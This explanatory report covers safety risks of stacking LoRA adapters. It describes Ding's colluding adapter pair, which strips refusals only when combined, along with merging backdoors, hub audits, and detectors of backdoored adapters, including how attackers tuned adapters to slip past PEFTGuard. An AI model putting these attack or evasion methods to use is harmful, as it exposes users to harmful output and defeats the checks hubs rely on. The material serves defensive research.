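Ding also varied the weight of each adapter and measured how likely the model was to give a harmful answer or a refusal. One adapter at full weight left refusals about as likely but made harmful answers somewhat more likely. Both together made harmful answers much more likely and refusals much less likely. This looks like the threshold pattern in the earlier three-adapter example. Someone checking a single adapter might therefore notice the shift by recording these likelihoods, but nobody has compared it with the shifts that harmless adapters cause, which could be just as large.

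The unsafe region in these measurements covers a range of weights around full strength. Ding infers that small changes to the weights would not stop the attack, but did not count harmful answers at other weights.

Splitting the attack among more than two adapters changed the results little. On Llama, according to HarmBench's classifier, two colluding adapters reached 60.5%, three reached 65.4% and four reached 65.1%. A single openly harmful adapter reached 52.5%, so splitting the attack did not weaken it. However, Ding points out that each extra adapter makes a user less likely to load the full set.

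### The coding adapter

To check whether stacking any two adapters could break a model's refusals, Ding trained a third adapter on ordinary coding examples and loaded it with each colluding adapter in turn. Ding reports the results of this control without naming the model, the list of requests or the judge, but the base model's figures match those for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench with HarmBench's classifier. The table adds the corresponding figures from the main test.

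| Adapters loaded | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Style | 0.9% |
| Math | 1.6% |
| Coding | 16.0% |
| Coding and style | 16.4% |
| Coding and math | 4.3% |
| Style and math | 60.5% |

Neither mixed pair came close to 60.5%, so a user who combined one colluding adapter with this coding adapter would not have set off the attack. This shows that the colluding adapters depend on each other, but the test used only one control adapter on one model, so it doesn't rule out accidental safety collapses with other adapters or models.

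The benign coding adapter nearly tripled the base model's harmful compliance rate, to 16.0%, while each malicious adapter lowered it. A hub that rejected every adapter with a rate above 10% would turn away the coding adapter and accept both halves of the attack. An adapter's score on a refusal test therefore doesn't show whether its creator meant harm.

The 10.4-point increase also bears on the earlier disagreement about how much damage harmless training does. It falls between the small rises that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, and the much higher rates that Asif and Amiri measured. It has a proper baseline, since Ding used the same model, requests and judge before and after training. But it comes from one adapter, apparently trained once, and Ding gives no Llama Guard figure for it. The results of Fraser and colleagues suggest that a second coding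 adapter trained with another random seed could have scored quite differently.

In the mixed pairs, the adapters' separate scores predicted the combined score poorly. Each colluding adapter lowered compliance by four to five points when loaded alone. Adding the math adapter to the coding adapter lowered the rate from 16.0% to 4.3%, while adding the style adapter left it unchanged. So a stack can also be safer than its least safe adapter.

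### Backdoors that merging preserves or completes

Ding compares Colluding LoRA with composite backdoors, which spread an attack over several components but still need a trigger in the input. The comparison includes two merging attacks that work differently.

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) attacked image classifiers by putting the whole backdoor in one contributed model, while everyone else's models were clean. Because merging scales down every model's changes, existing backdoors succeeded less than 20% of the time in merged models, while the new one succeeded more than 90% of the time. It could also affect tasks that the attacker's model was never meant for. In one example, a backdoored model for everyday objects makes the merged model classify a speed limit sign as a stop sign whenever the image contains the trigger. *LoRATK* applied a similar idea to adapters. *RogueMerge*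 (2026) extends it to merged language models that generate text, where one malicious contributor is again enough, even without knowing how the user will merge the models.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor divided between models that are later merged. Before merging, each model ignores the trigger, and the attack succeeds no more often than random guessing would. After merging, it succeeds nearly every time. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the usual danger, in which one bad component compromises the merged model. They tested the attack on image classifiers, on BERT (an older kind of language model), and on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, where the two components were adapters. It worked with four merging methods, including TIES and DARE.

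In both studies, the backdoor makes the merged model mislabel inputs that contain the trigger, while it would still classify ordinary inputs correctly. Ding's pair does more damage because it removes refusals for every user and every prompt, but this also makes it easier to find, since anyone who sends the stack a few harmful requests will see it comply.

### A second attack without a trigger

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used no trigger, but they modified whole models rather than adapters. They took two fine-tuned models from each of three families, altered both and merged them. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that drew harmful answers from the merged models, and from each model alone where that was tested.

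| Family | Originals alone | Originals merged | Altered models alone | Altered models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3%, 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0%, 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0%, 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1%, 26.2% | 85.4% |

The merged results resemble Ding's, but the altered models were much easier to spot individually. Three of the six gave harmful answers over 20 percentage points more often than the originals, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the altered models as about as safe. All six also lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU. A downloader who compared an altered model with its original would have had good reason to reject the altered one.

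The effect also depended on how the user merged the models. When Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the combined changes at 0.4 of full strength or less, the attack had little effect, and Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 20.0% of requests. The rate on Mistral was 84.8% with a 60/40 split and 46.9% with a 90/10 split. Where they don't state the merging settings, they used the most harmful ones they found in a search, so the headline rates are closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would get. Lowering the strength in their tests also moved the merged model toward a pretrained model, whereas lowering an adapter's weight moves it back toward a model that refuses. Their results suggest that lower weights might prevent a colluding pair of adapters from causing harm, but this would have to be tested on adapters.

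### How much one study can carry

*Colluding LoRA* has a single author, Ding, who works at a research arm of Mercedes-Benz. The models it tests have 2 to 8 billion weights. The main results come from one pair of adapters per model, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Automatic judges scored the answers, and their estimates of how many answers from a pair were unsafe differed by as much as 43 points. Ding combined adapters only by plain sum, and the results don't cover TIES, DARE or stacks that include other people's adapters.

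The study still shows that two adapters can each pass a refusal test and together make a model answer most harmful requests. One clear counterexample like this is enough to refute the claim that passing the test guarantees a safe stack. The jump is far too large to be noise, and it appears on all three models whichever judge does the scoring. The results of Li, Zhang and colleagues, a separate group using another method, make it less likely that the effect comes from a quirk of one person's setup.

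The study doesn't show how often this happens on real hubs. Ding uploaded no adapters, so nobody knows whether users would load such a pair. The results also provide little evidence about accidental failures, since Ding designed the pair to fail, and the one unrelated adapter in the control did not cause a collapse. It is also unknown whether the attack works on much larger or newer models.

### Counting the combinations

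A hub can test every adapter it hosts, but Ding argues that it can't test every combination. With N adapters, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. For a hub with 10,000 adapters, that makes

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6 = 166,616,670,000 triples

Suppose, as a rough guess, that testing one set takes a minute on one graphics card and that the hub has 1,000 cards.

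| Sets to test | Number | Time on 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | 10,000 | 10 minutes |
| Pairs | 49,995,000 | 35 days |
| Triples | about 167 billion | 317 years |

On these assumptions, testing every pair is expensive but feasible for a rich hub, while testing every triple is infeasible. The hub could not even keep up with new uploads, because each one creates 10,000 new pairs, which take ten minutes to test, and 49,995,000 new triples, which take another 35 days. Ding's figure of 2 to the power of 10,000 is larger still because it counts every possible subset, including stacks of thousands of adapters that nobody would load.

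The true number could be lower or higher. Only adapters for the same base model are meant to be combined, so if the 10,000 were divided evenly among ten base models, there would be about a tenth as many pairs and a hundredth as many triples. But each set can behave differently at different weights and under different merging methods, and each variation needs its own test.

A hub could check all pairs with little computation if it had a rule that didn't require running the model. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) tried this for agent skills, which are add-ons that let an AI system use tools such as files or the web. Its scanner applied a fixed rule to 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills, looking for dangerous combinations such as one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the network. It flagged 22% of the pairs, but a human audit of 200 flagged cases suggested that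 only about 18% of the warnings were valid. A comparable rule for adapters would be harder to write, because an adapter is a set of numbers and does not come with a list of capabilities that a program can check, as skills do.

### Testing one stack instead of millions

The 49,995,000 possible pairs are a problem for a hub that wants to test them all, but a user loading two adapters only has to test that pair, by sending harmful requests to the model with both loaded. Wang and colleagues also identify checking the merged model as the defense against their attack.

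The number of possible pairs is a problem for the attacker too. A user who picked two of 10,000 adapters at random would have one chance in 49,995,000 of picking a particular pair. Ding therefore assumes that the attacker steers users, by releasing the adapters as a matching set or by recommending in their documentation that people use them together. Steering makes the attack far more likely to work, but it also lets the hub identify which sets to test. If each of the 10,000 adapters recommended three others, there would be at most 30,000 pairs, which the 1,000 cards could check in half an hour. Checking only these pairs would miss any set that the hub doesn't know people use. A server that applies only one adapter per request doesn't need this check.

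Testing the assembled model is a strong defense against Ding's attack as long as users do it and repeat it whenever they change an adapter or its weight. It is a weaker defense against a backdoor split between adapters. The two adapters from Wang and colleagues would pass every check run on them individually, and the merged model would also pass an ordinary check unless the tester happened to include the trigger.

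## What audits of public adapter hubs have found

Ding never uploaded the colluding adapters, so they don't show what a user is likely to find on a real hub. Two groups have examined adapters that people published on Hugging Face. Aharon and colleagues checked whether the adapters suited the model a user might load them onto, and another group tried to reuse nearly 1,000 adapters made for a single model. Both set out to measure ordinary skills, so their findings are only indirect evidence about refusals.

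### Two checks on 80 public adapters

While choosing adapters for their merging experiments, Aharon and colleagues found two defective ones and wanted to know how common such adapters were. They searched Hugging Face for LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, using several variants of each model's name. They removed duplicates and adapters they had already picked by hand, shuffled the rest and took 40 for each model.

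An adapter passed if its files loaded, its settings file named the exact base model under test, and the norm of its weight change, taken over all layers together, exceeded 1.0.

Six of the 80 adapters (7.5%) passed, and 18 did not load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 (66%) listed a different base model and 11 (18%) had a weight change near zero. The researchers repeated the audit for three more models. The last two columns of this table give shares of the adapters that loaded.

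| Base model under test | Passed | Named a different base | Weight change near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6 of 40 | 43% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0 of 40 | 96% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 40 | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 of 40 | 91% | 3% |

Over all five models, 18 of 200 adapters passed, or 9%.

Adapters that failed the audit may still work well on the base model they name. Almost all the Mistral adapters that loaded named v0.1 or v0.2 as their base, and they failed because the auditors were testing v0.3. In their main text, Aharon and colleagues describe the 7.5% as the share that pass for their "declared base", but every adapter matches the base it declares, and the audit compared adapters with the base the auditors had chosen. The 66% therefore estimates how often someone who searches by name and loads a result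 without reading its settings file would get a mismatch. Reading one field in that file would have caught every mismatch the audit counted, since the auditors read the same field.

The exact comparison of names may also have rejected some adapters that would have worked. The audit's Llama model was a copy of Meta's that another organization, NousResearch, had uploaded under its own name. Aharon and colleagues mention no allowance for copies. If they made none, the check would have counted an adapter that named Meta's original as a mismatch.

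The Llama counts don't add up, either. Of the 35 adapters that loaded, 15 named another base, 10 had a change near zero and six passed, which leaves at least four unexplained. Counting those four as passes would raise the overall pass rate to 12.5%. Six passes in a sample of 80 are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The sample came from search results, which favor some uploads over others. Aharon and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that users find adapters by searching.

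The minimum length of 1.0 is a rough cutoff. The general language adapter in the researchers' merging experiments barely passed, with a length of 1.07, yet it clearly lowered Llama's GSM8K score. An adapter with a length of 0.9 would fail but might lower the score just as much. The researchers say any cutoff from 0.1 to 1.5 would classify their hand-picked adapters the same way, but a cutoff of 1.5 would reject the general language adapter.

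Passing both checks is little evidence that an adapter is safe. Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter with a backdoor, or one built to remove refusals, could pass them.

### The two defective adapters

One of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues found by hand was described as improving coding in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but its weight change had a length of only 0.02. On ten short prompts, the model wrote the same text with and without the adapter, and adding it to the stack of four lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.3 points. The file size did not reflect how small the change was. The file was 160 MB, while the file for the math adapter, whose weight change was about 800 times as long, was 13 MB.

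The researchers don't say why the adapter was empty. LoRA training starts with the B matrix at zero, so an adapter that someone uploaded after almost no training would look like this. An empty adapter shouldn't change refusals, but including many of them in a survey of hub adapters could mislead researchers, because the average effect on refusals would look smaller than the effect of adapters that change the model.

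The other defective adapter's hub page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file named Llama 3 8B Instruct as the base. Loading the adapter by name would load Llama 3, the model its maker had trained it on, but a user who followed the page and attached the adapter to a copy of Llama 3.1 already in memory would get a mismatch and no error message.

This was the fifth adapter in the merging experiments, the one that reduced the stack's GSM8K score by more than a third. Its weight change had a length of 46, nearly three times that of the math adapter. On the ten short prompts, however, its effect on the model's next-word predictions was within the range of the four sound adapters, and the model's top choice stayed the same on 80% of the prompts. Aharon and colleagues explain that Llama 3 and 3.1 share a design and most of their training, so the mismatched model still writes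 coherent text. Someone who tried a few prompts after loading the adapter would probably not have noticed a problem.

Aharon and colleagues attribute the lost math score to the mismatch, but they report no test of the adapter on Llama 3, its intended base, where a change that large might damage math too. They also found two mismatches among four adapters they had picked for Mistral v0.3, with lengths of 3.6 and 7.2, but left both out of the merging tests.

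### What a mismatch could do to refusals

An adapter changes a model's refusal score by u·ΔWx, where ΔW is the adapter's weight change, u is the model's refusal direction and x is the layer's input. Moving the adapter to another model keeps ΔW but changes u and x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adapter's correction ΔWx for a harmful request is (0.2, −0.9). On the model used in training, with refusal direction (1, 0), the correction raises the refusal score by 0.2. On a model with refusal direction (0, 1), the same correction lowers it by 0.9. Releases as close as Llama 3 and 3.1 probably differ much less than this, but even careful refusal tests on the intended base model do not measure refusals on another.

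Using an adapter with the wrong base model does not necessarily weaken refusals. When Lee and colleagues erased random directions from a model's activations, its refusals did not change, so an adapter whose changes are unrelated to the new model's refusal directions might have little effect on them. A change as damaging as the mislabeled adapter's could also garble the model's answers to harmful requests, and safety judges are unreliable on garbled text.

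Confusing the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of a model has more predictable effects. Let P, S and D again stand for the pretrained weights, the refusal training and the adapter's change. If someone trains an adapter on the instruction-trained model, P + S, and a user attaches it to the pretrained one, the result is P + D, which lacks the refusal training. Testing the adapter on its own base would not reveal this. If the adapter was instead trained on the pretrained model and attached to the instruction-trained one, the result is P + S + D. This keeps all of S, but D was trained on a model that had few refusals to preserve, so nothing in the training discouraged changes that work against S.

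Aharon and colleagues tested the mismatched Llama adapter on math and programming problems, not on harmful requests, so their result doesn't show whether the mismatch also weakens refusals.

### Nearly 1,000 adapters for one model

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) report in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. They collected the ones for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had more than any other model at the time. They excluded adapters that had no license information, weren't in the safetensors format or had unusual settings. They also removed files that contained abnormally large or invalid numbers or whose shapes didn't fit the stated base model. This left 958 adapters. Aharon and colleagues object that these filters can't detect an adapter trained on the wrong version, so the pool may include some like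 the mislabeled one.

Most of the adapters (94%) have a rank of 8, 16, 32 or 64. About 80% change all the attention and feed-forward matrices, the two large sets of weights in each layer, and only 14% change attention alone. Ding's colluding adapters changed only attention, so a typical community adapter changes more of the model than they did.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether combining these adapters makes a model better at a new task. They used 62 tasks, including science questions, math problems and tweet classification, and assumed that a user has 100 labeled examples of each. The user can use these examples to tune the weight of each adapter in the stack or to train a new adapter from scratch. The table shows average accuracy across all 62 tasks.

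| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 46.7% |
| Average of 30 randomly chosen community adapters | 49.6% |
| 30 well-scoring community adapters, tuned weights | 65.2% |
| New adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| New adapter and 30 community adapters, tuned weights | 67.5% |
| New adapter and 30 adapters filled with random numbers, tuned weights | 67.2% |

Training one new adapter worked about as well as combining 30 community adapters. Using both gained another 1.8 points, but nearly all of that gain remained when the researchers replaced the community adapters with random numbers. They suspect that the extra adapters mostly keep the new one from overfitting its 100 examples, and that little skill passes from one adapter to another. Results were similar with Qwen 3 4B and 1,956 adapters, where the new adapter scored 66.8% alone and 68.1% combined with 30 others.

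Combining adapters can help when their tasks are closely related. Liu and colleagues trained their own adapters for the 62 tasks and combined each with the others that did best on its task. This worked better than using community adapters, but the advantage faded as they removed the most relevant of their own adapters. They say the sparse information on public adapters makes it hard to tell why the community ones helped so little.

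A user with 100 labeled examples gains little from stacking strangers' adapters and takes on 30 unknown changes to the weights that refusals depend on. Tuning doesn't reduce that risk, because it adjusts each adapter's weight to improve accuracy on the task, without regard to refusals. The finding applies less to users who want a writing style or a persona, which may have no labeled examples or right answers.

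### Uploads, downloads and deployments

The 958 adapters came from about 294 accounts. At least half contributed only one of them, while one account contributed 99. A downloader therefore often has no other work by the same person to judge them by, and any average over the adapters gives the most active account about a tenth of the weight.

Neither study shows which adapters people use. Download counts would not reliably measure this, because a program can download an adapter many times without anyone using it, while a company can download one once and serve it to thousands of customers. File counts also don't show which adapters people load together. Many of the most heavily used adapters may never appear on a hub, since organizations can train their own and keep them private.

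A file listing doesn't show which requests a model refuses either, so auditors have to run the models to find out. Testing all 958 adapters one at a time would take about 16 hours on one graphics card, assuming one minute per test, the same rough guess used earlier for Ding's combinations. Computing time is therefore not a strong reason to leave refusals out of a hub audit, though testing adapters this way would miss backdoors and colluding adapters.

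### What Hugging Face checks at upload

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository, the folder that holds an adapter's files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each file gets a badge marking it as fine or infected. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it. A missing badge can mean the scan is pending or has failed, so it is not a sign of safety.

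Hugging Face gives pickle files extra attention because loading one can run code hidden inside it. Its *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the functions each pickle file uses, and the company advises users to load models from people they trust. Its scanning tool looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Zanki, a security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, argued that such lists can't keep up as threats change.

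The hub also displays scan results from two outside companies. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks hidden in pickle, Keras and other files. Hugging Face notes that code in model files is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner examines the code itself. A further scan looks for secrets, such as passwords, that users have uploaded by mistake.

All of these scans look for dangerous code or leaked information, and Hugging Face lists no test of how a model behaves. An adapter can remove refusals without containing any code, because its weights are ordinary numbers in a valid format. Such an adapter could be stored as safetensors, a format that can't hide a program, and correctly pass these scans while still making the model answer harmful requests.

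Publishers write the model cards that describe their adapters, and a card can contradict the adapter's settings file, as the mislabeled Llama adapter's did. Hugging Face also suggests relying on signed commits, which are digital proof of who made a change. A signature helps users avoid impostors, but it can't show how an adapter affects refusals.

### OWASP's guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise the base model, either when people merge models or when a program such as vLLM downloads an adapter and applies it to a running model. In one of its scenarios, a compromised supplier provides an adapter that someone merges into a model on Hugging Face. In another, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and tampers with an adapter meant for models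 that run on people's own devices. These scenarios illustrate possible attacks and don't indicate how often they happen.

OWASP notes that model cards don't guarantee a model's origin, and that an attacker can take over a publisher's account or create a similar one. It recommends using verifiable sources, keeping an inventory of components, and checking signatures and file hashes, which change if anyone alters the file. These measures protect against tampering after publication, but not against a publisher who builds in the harm, because a malicious adapter's hash is as valid as any other.

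OWASP's advice to attack a model deliberately before adopting it, especially in the ways one plans to use it, is more useful against that threat. OWASP also cautions that an attacker can train a model to do well on published safety tests while hiding a trigger. However, the entry treats a bad adapter as a single compromised part, so a reader could follow it, vet every adapter separately, and still load Ding's pair.

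OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks ranked supply-chain risks third. They rank fourth in the new edition, published on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026), according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, now ranks third.

### Loading adapters into a running server

vLLM can add adapters while it is serving users. This feature is off by default, and an operator must change two settings to allow it. vLLM's *Security* calls it "not a secure operation" and tells operators to let only trusted administrators use it. An API key, a password for programs, covers the adapter-loading commands, but the developers warn against relying on the key alone because it leaves other sensitive commands open.

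With an additional plugin, a vLLM server can download an unfamiliar adapter from Hugging Face when a request names it. The operator first lists the permitted repositories, and the server checks that the adapter's folder exists and contains a settings file. vLLM describes these remote downloads as insecure and not intended for production. The operator approves repositories by name, so the server could download files that the publisher changed after the operator reviewed them.

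Operators can replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, which is useful when a training program updates the adapter repeatedly. Users who send requests to that name then get a different model, and any earlier refusal test was run on weights that are no longer loaded.

NVIDIA gives similar advice for Dynamo, its software for serving models with vLLM and other programs. It tells operators to keep the interface that loads adapters on a trusted network, away from untrusted clients. This limits who can load an adapter, but a trusted administrator who follows the advice can still choose a popular hub adapter that weakens the model's refusals for every user who selects it.

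## Screening adapters before they are loaded

Hugging Face's upload scans look for dangerous code, so they can't catch an adapter whose only problem is its weights. Researchers have built other tools for this, all of which check one adapter at a time in one of two ways. Weight-based detectors read the adapter's file without running the model. Probe-based detectors load the adapter onto its base model, send a fixed set of prompts and look for suspicious answers.

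Lelle, who studied backdoors in prompt-injection classifiers, built both a weight-based and a probe-based detector. The weight-based one takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so it could screen 10,000 adapters in under three hours. The probe-based one puts each of 21 phrases in front of each of 60 test prompts, which requires 1,260 answers per adapter, or 12.6 million for 10,000 adapters. The weight-based detector also doesn't require guessing the attacker's trigger. But probing shows what an adapter does, whereas a weight-based detector can only show that a file resembles others known to be bad.

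Most studies report a detector's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every clean adapter scores as more suspicious than every bad one.

### From a weight change to a verdict

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe a detector simple enough to follow from start to finish. It examines the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in the model's 21st layer. For each one, it multiplies the adapter's B and A to get the weight change ΔW, then computes the singular values, which are the sizes of the independent parts that make up the change. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of these per matrix, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest.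 The detector reduces each weight change to five numbers:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the length of the change, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
- concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), the largest part's share of the total
- entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where each p is one singular value's share of the total; it is high when the parts are of similar size
- kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest

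Two rank-4 changes with invented singular values show how the middle three statistics work:

| Singular values | Length | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 4.24 | 0.375 | 1.32 |
| 6, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.12 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The singular values add up to eight in both rows, but in the second row one value is much larger than the others. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second row, because a backdoor is often one simple rule that links a trigger to a response.

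Five statistics for four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. The detector rescales each number by its average and spread among the training adapters, giving z₁ to z₂₀, and combines them by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b))

Training on labeled adapters sets the weights w and the constant b. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the detector flags any adapter that scores above a threshold. The threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score among labeled adapters held back from training. For Qwen, it was 0.417.

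Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built separate detectors for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each detector needed its own 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for training and setting the threshold. Each then correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters it was tested on.

Fifty clean adapters are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, though. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50. The test adapters also closely resembled the training ones. The clean ones came from four of the eight datasets behind the clean training adapters, and the backdoored ones used the same two kinds of trigger. All the adapters had rank 16 and seem to have changed only the one layer that the detector reads.

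### How well weight-based detectors transfer

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network that learns for itself which features to use. The network takes as input the full weight changes to two attention matrices in every layer. For Llama 2 7B, that is 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or more than a billion numbers. To train and test such networks, the researchers made 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters covering several base models, LoRA variants and kinds of trigger.

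When the training and test adapters were of the same kind, accuracy on Llama 2 7B was between 98.3% and 100% for 11 combinations of dataset and attack. It was in the same range for all seven language models tested, from the small RoBERTa to Llama 2 13B. Training on as few as 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy.

The results were much less consistent on types of adapter not seen in training. A network trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA, but on a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0. A network trained on AdaLoRA adapters classified them all correctly, so the backdoors also left traces in those weights, but different from those in ordinary LoRA adapters.

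Accuracy was also poor on new types of attack. When Sun and colleagues trained a network on one of four attack types and tested it on each of the other three, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. The AUC in these cases was higher, between 0.66 and 0.97, so the scores still carried some information but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training on three attack types at once, with some additional techniques, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new network.

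Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who had a copy of the detector and adjusted their adapters to evade it. The strongest adjustments got every adapter through, but the hidden behavior then appeared less than half the time, compared with 99.9% before. They conclude that evading the detector weakens the attack. Yet many attackers might accept a milder adjustment, which got 65% of the adapters through, with the hidden behavior still appearing 79% of the time and no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

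Lelle's weight-based detector measures how much the size of the weight change, adjusted for matrix dimensions, varies across the 196 matrices that an adapter alters. This single statistic perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B from four clean ones, but the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

On 23 adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC fell to 0.65. The best of Lelle's 19 candidate statistics reached 0.70 and could catch only nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. Changing the random seed shifted the main statistic more than adding a backdoor did.

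On Llama 3.2 1B, the main statistic was again near chance, at 0.56, but four others scored a perfect 1. That test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters, so a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Lelle reports ten statistics for this model, so one perfect score would be unsurprising. Four are more convincing, but three of them measure nearly the same thing, the average size of the changes.

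A threshold can also fail when only the rank changes. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters caught none of the backdoored rank-8 adapters and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. This is easy to fix, since the settings file gives the rank and a detector could use a separate threshold for each rank.

The two 2026 studies disagree about which measures of the weights best reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the length of the weight change, averaged over the four matrices, was among the weakest clues, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. Lelle found the reverse, with measures of size the strongest in a model with 1.5 billion weights and measures of concentration near chance. The difference may come from how each study built its adapters. Lelle trained every adapter on one task, so a small change in size stood out, whereas the other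 study's clean adapters covered eight datasets and probably varied more in size. The backdoors also differed, since one kind made the model write a strange fixed word and the other made it give a wrong but ordinary label.

### Probing for an unknown trigger

Lelle's probe-based detector tests whether certain phrases make an adapter misbehave. It puts each phrase in front of known prompt injections and records how often the adapter labels the injections harmless. It then computes the average rate across all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A backdoor that responds to one phrase produces a large gap, and one that responds to many also raises the average.

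On the same 34 adapters, both statistics perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the probes. The probes still contained several similar phrases that also set off the backdoor. When Lelle removed those too, the detector caught 25 or 26 of the backdoored adapters, depending on the statistic, and flagged none of the clean ones. The adapters it missed all had weak, unreliable backdoors.

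The detector transferred to other models better than the weight-based one did. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, it correctly classified all seven adapters tested on Qwen 7B and all four on Llama 1B, including one whose backdoor worked only about 30% of the time.

Changing the trigger hurt detection more. For a longer trigger made of common words, probes that didn't resemble it gave gaps of 0.019 to 0.031 for three backdoored adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap could not distinguish them. The average flagged two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold. How well probing works therefore depends on whether the tester happens to include a phrase close to the attacker's, and these backdoors can respond to quite different features of a phrase in different models.

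To use this detector, a tester must also know the adapter's job and what a wrong answer looks like. Lelle did not try it, but a tester could check a chat adapter by putting the phrases in front of harmful requests and counting how many of the requests the model answers.

### Weakened refusals without a backdoor

A detector trained to find backdoors is not trained to flag adapters that weaken refusals by accident. The 400 clean adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each model include 50 trained on Alpaca, 50 on Dolly and 50 on GSM8K. Training on each of these datasets has weakened refusals in some experiments. If any of these 150 adapters weakens refusals, the detector learned to label it clean. The label is correct about backdoors, but it would mislead a user who took "clean" to mean "safe". Detectors of this type also classified Ding's colluding adapters as benign.

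*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) came closer to the problem of lost refusals. Paul set the hypotheses and success criteria in advance, then made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Some came from preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers to favor. Paul reversed the preferences to make the model worse. Others came from steering, which calculates the adapter from the model's activations without any training. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate on 330 requests, as scored by a small version of Llama Guard 3.

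| Adapters | Number | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, trained on good answers | 10 | 11.2% |
| Preference training, harmlessness reversed | 8 | 26.6% |
| Preference training, helpfulness reversed | 6 | 15.3% |
| Steering, against refusals or toward flattery | 10 | No valid rate, incoherent text |
| Left over from a pilot study | 4 | Not in the main analysis |

For every layer, Paul computed the size of the weight change, statistics about its singular values, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these features perfectly separated healthy adapters from altered ones, and also the two kinds of reversed preference from each other, though these differed only in their training data. The directions mattered most, with coefficients about 30 times as large as those for size. These perfect scores come from test sets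 with only two to five adapters of each kind.

Paul then trained a classifier on healthy and preference-trained adapters and applied it to the steering adapters. Its AUC was 0.00 because it rated every steering adapter as healthier than every preference-trained one. A hub using this classifier would have accepted the adapters that did the most visible damage. This failure may be weak evidence about other training methods, however, because the steering adapters made the model write incoherent text at every strength tested. Llama Guard labeled nearly all of that text unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 of the answers.

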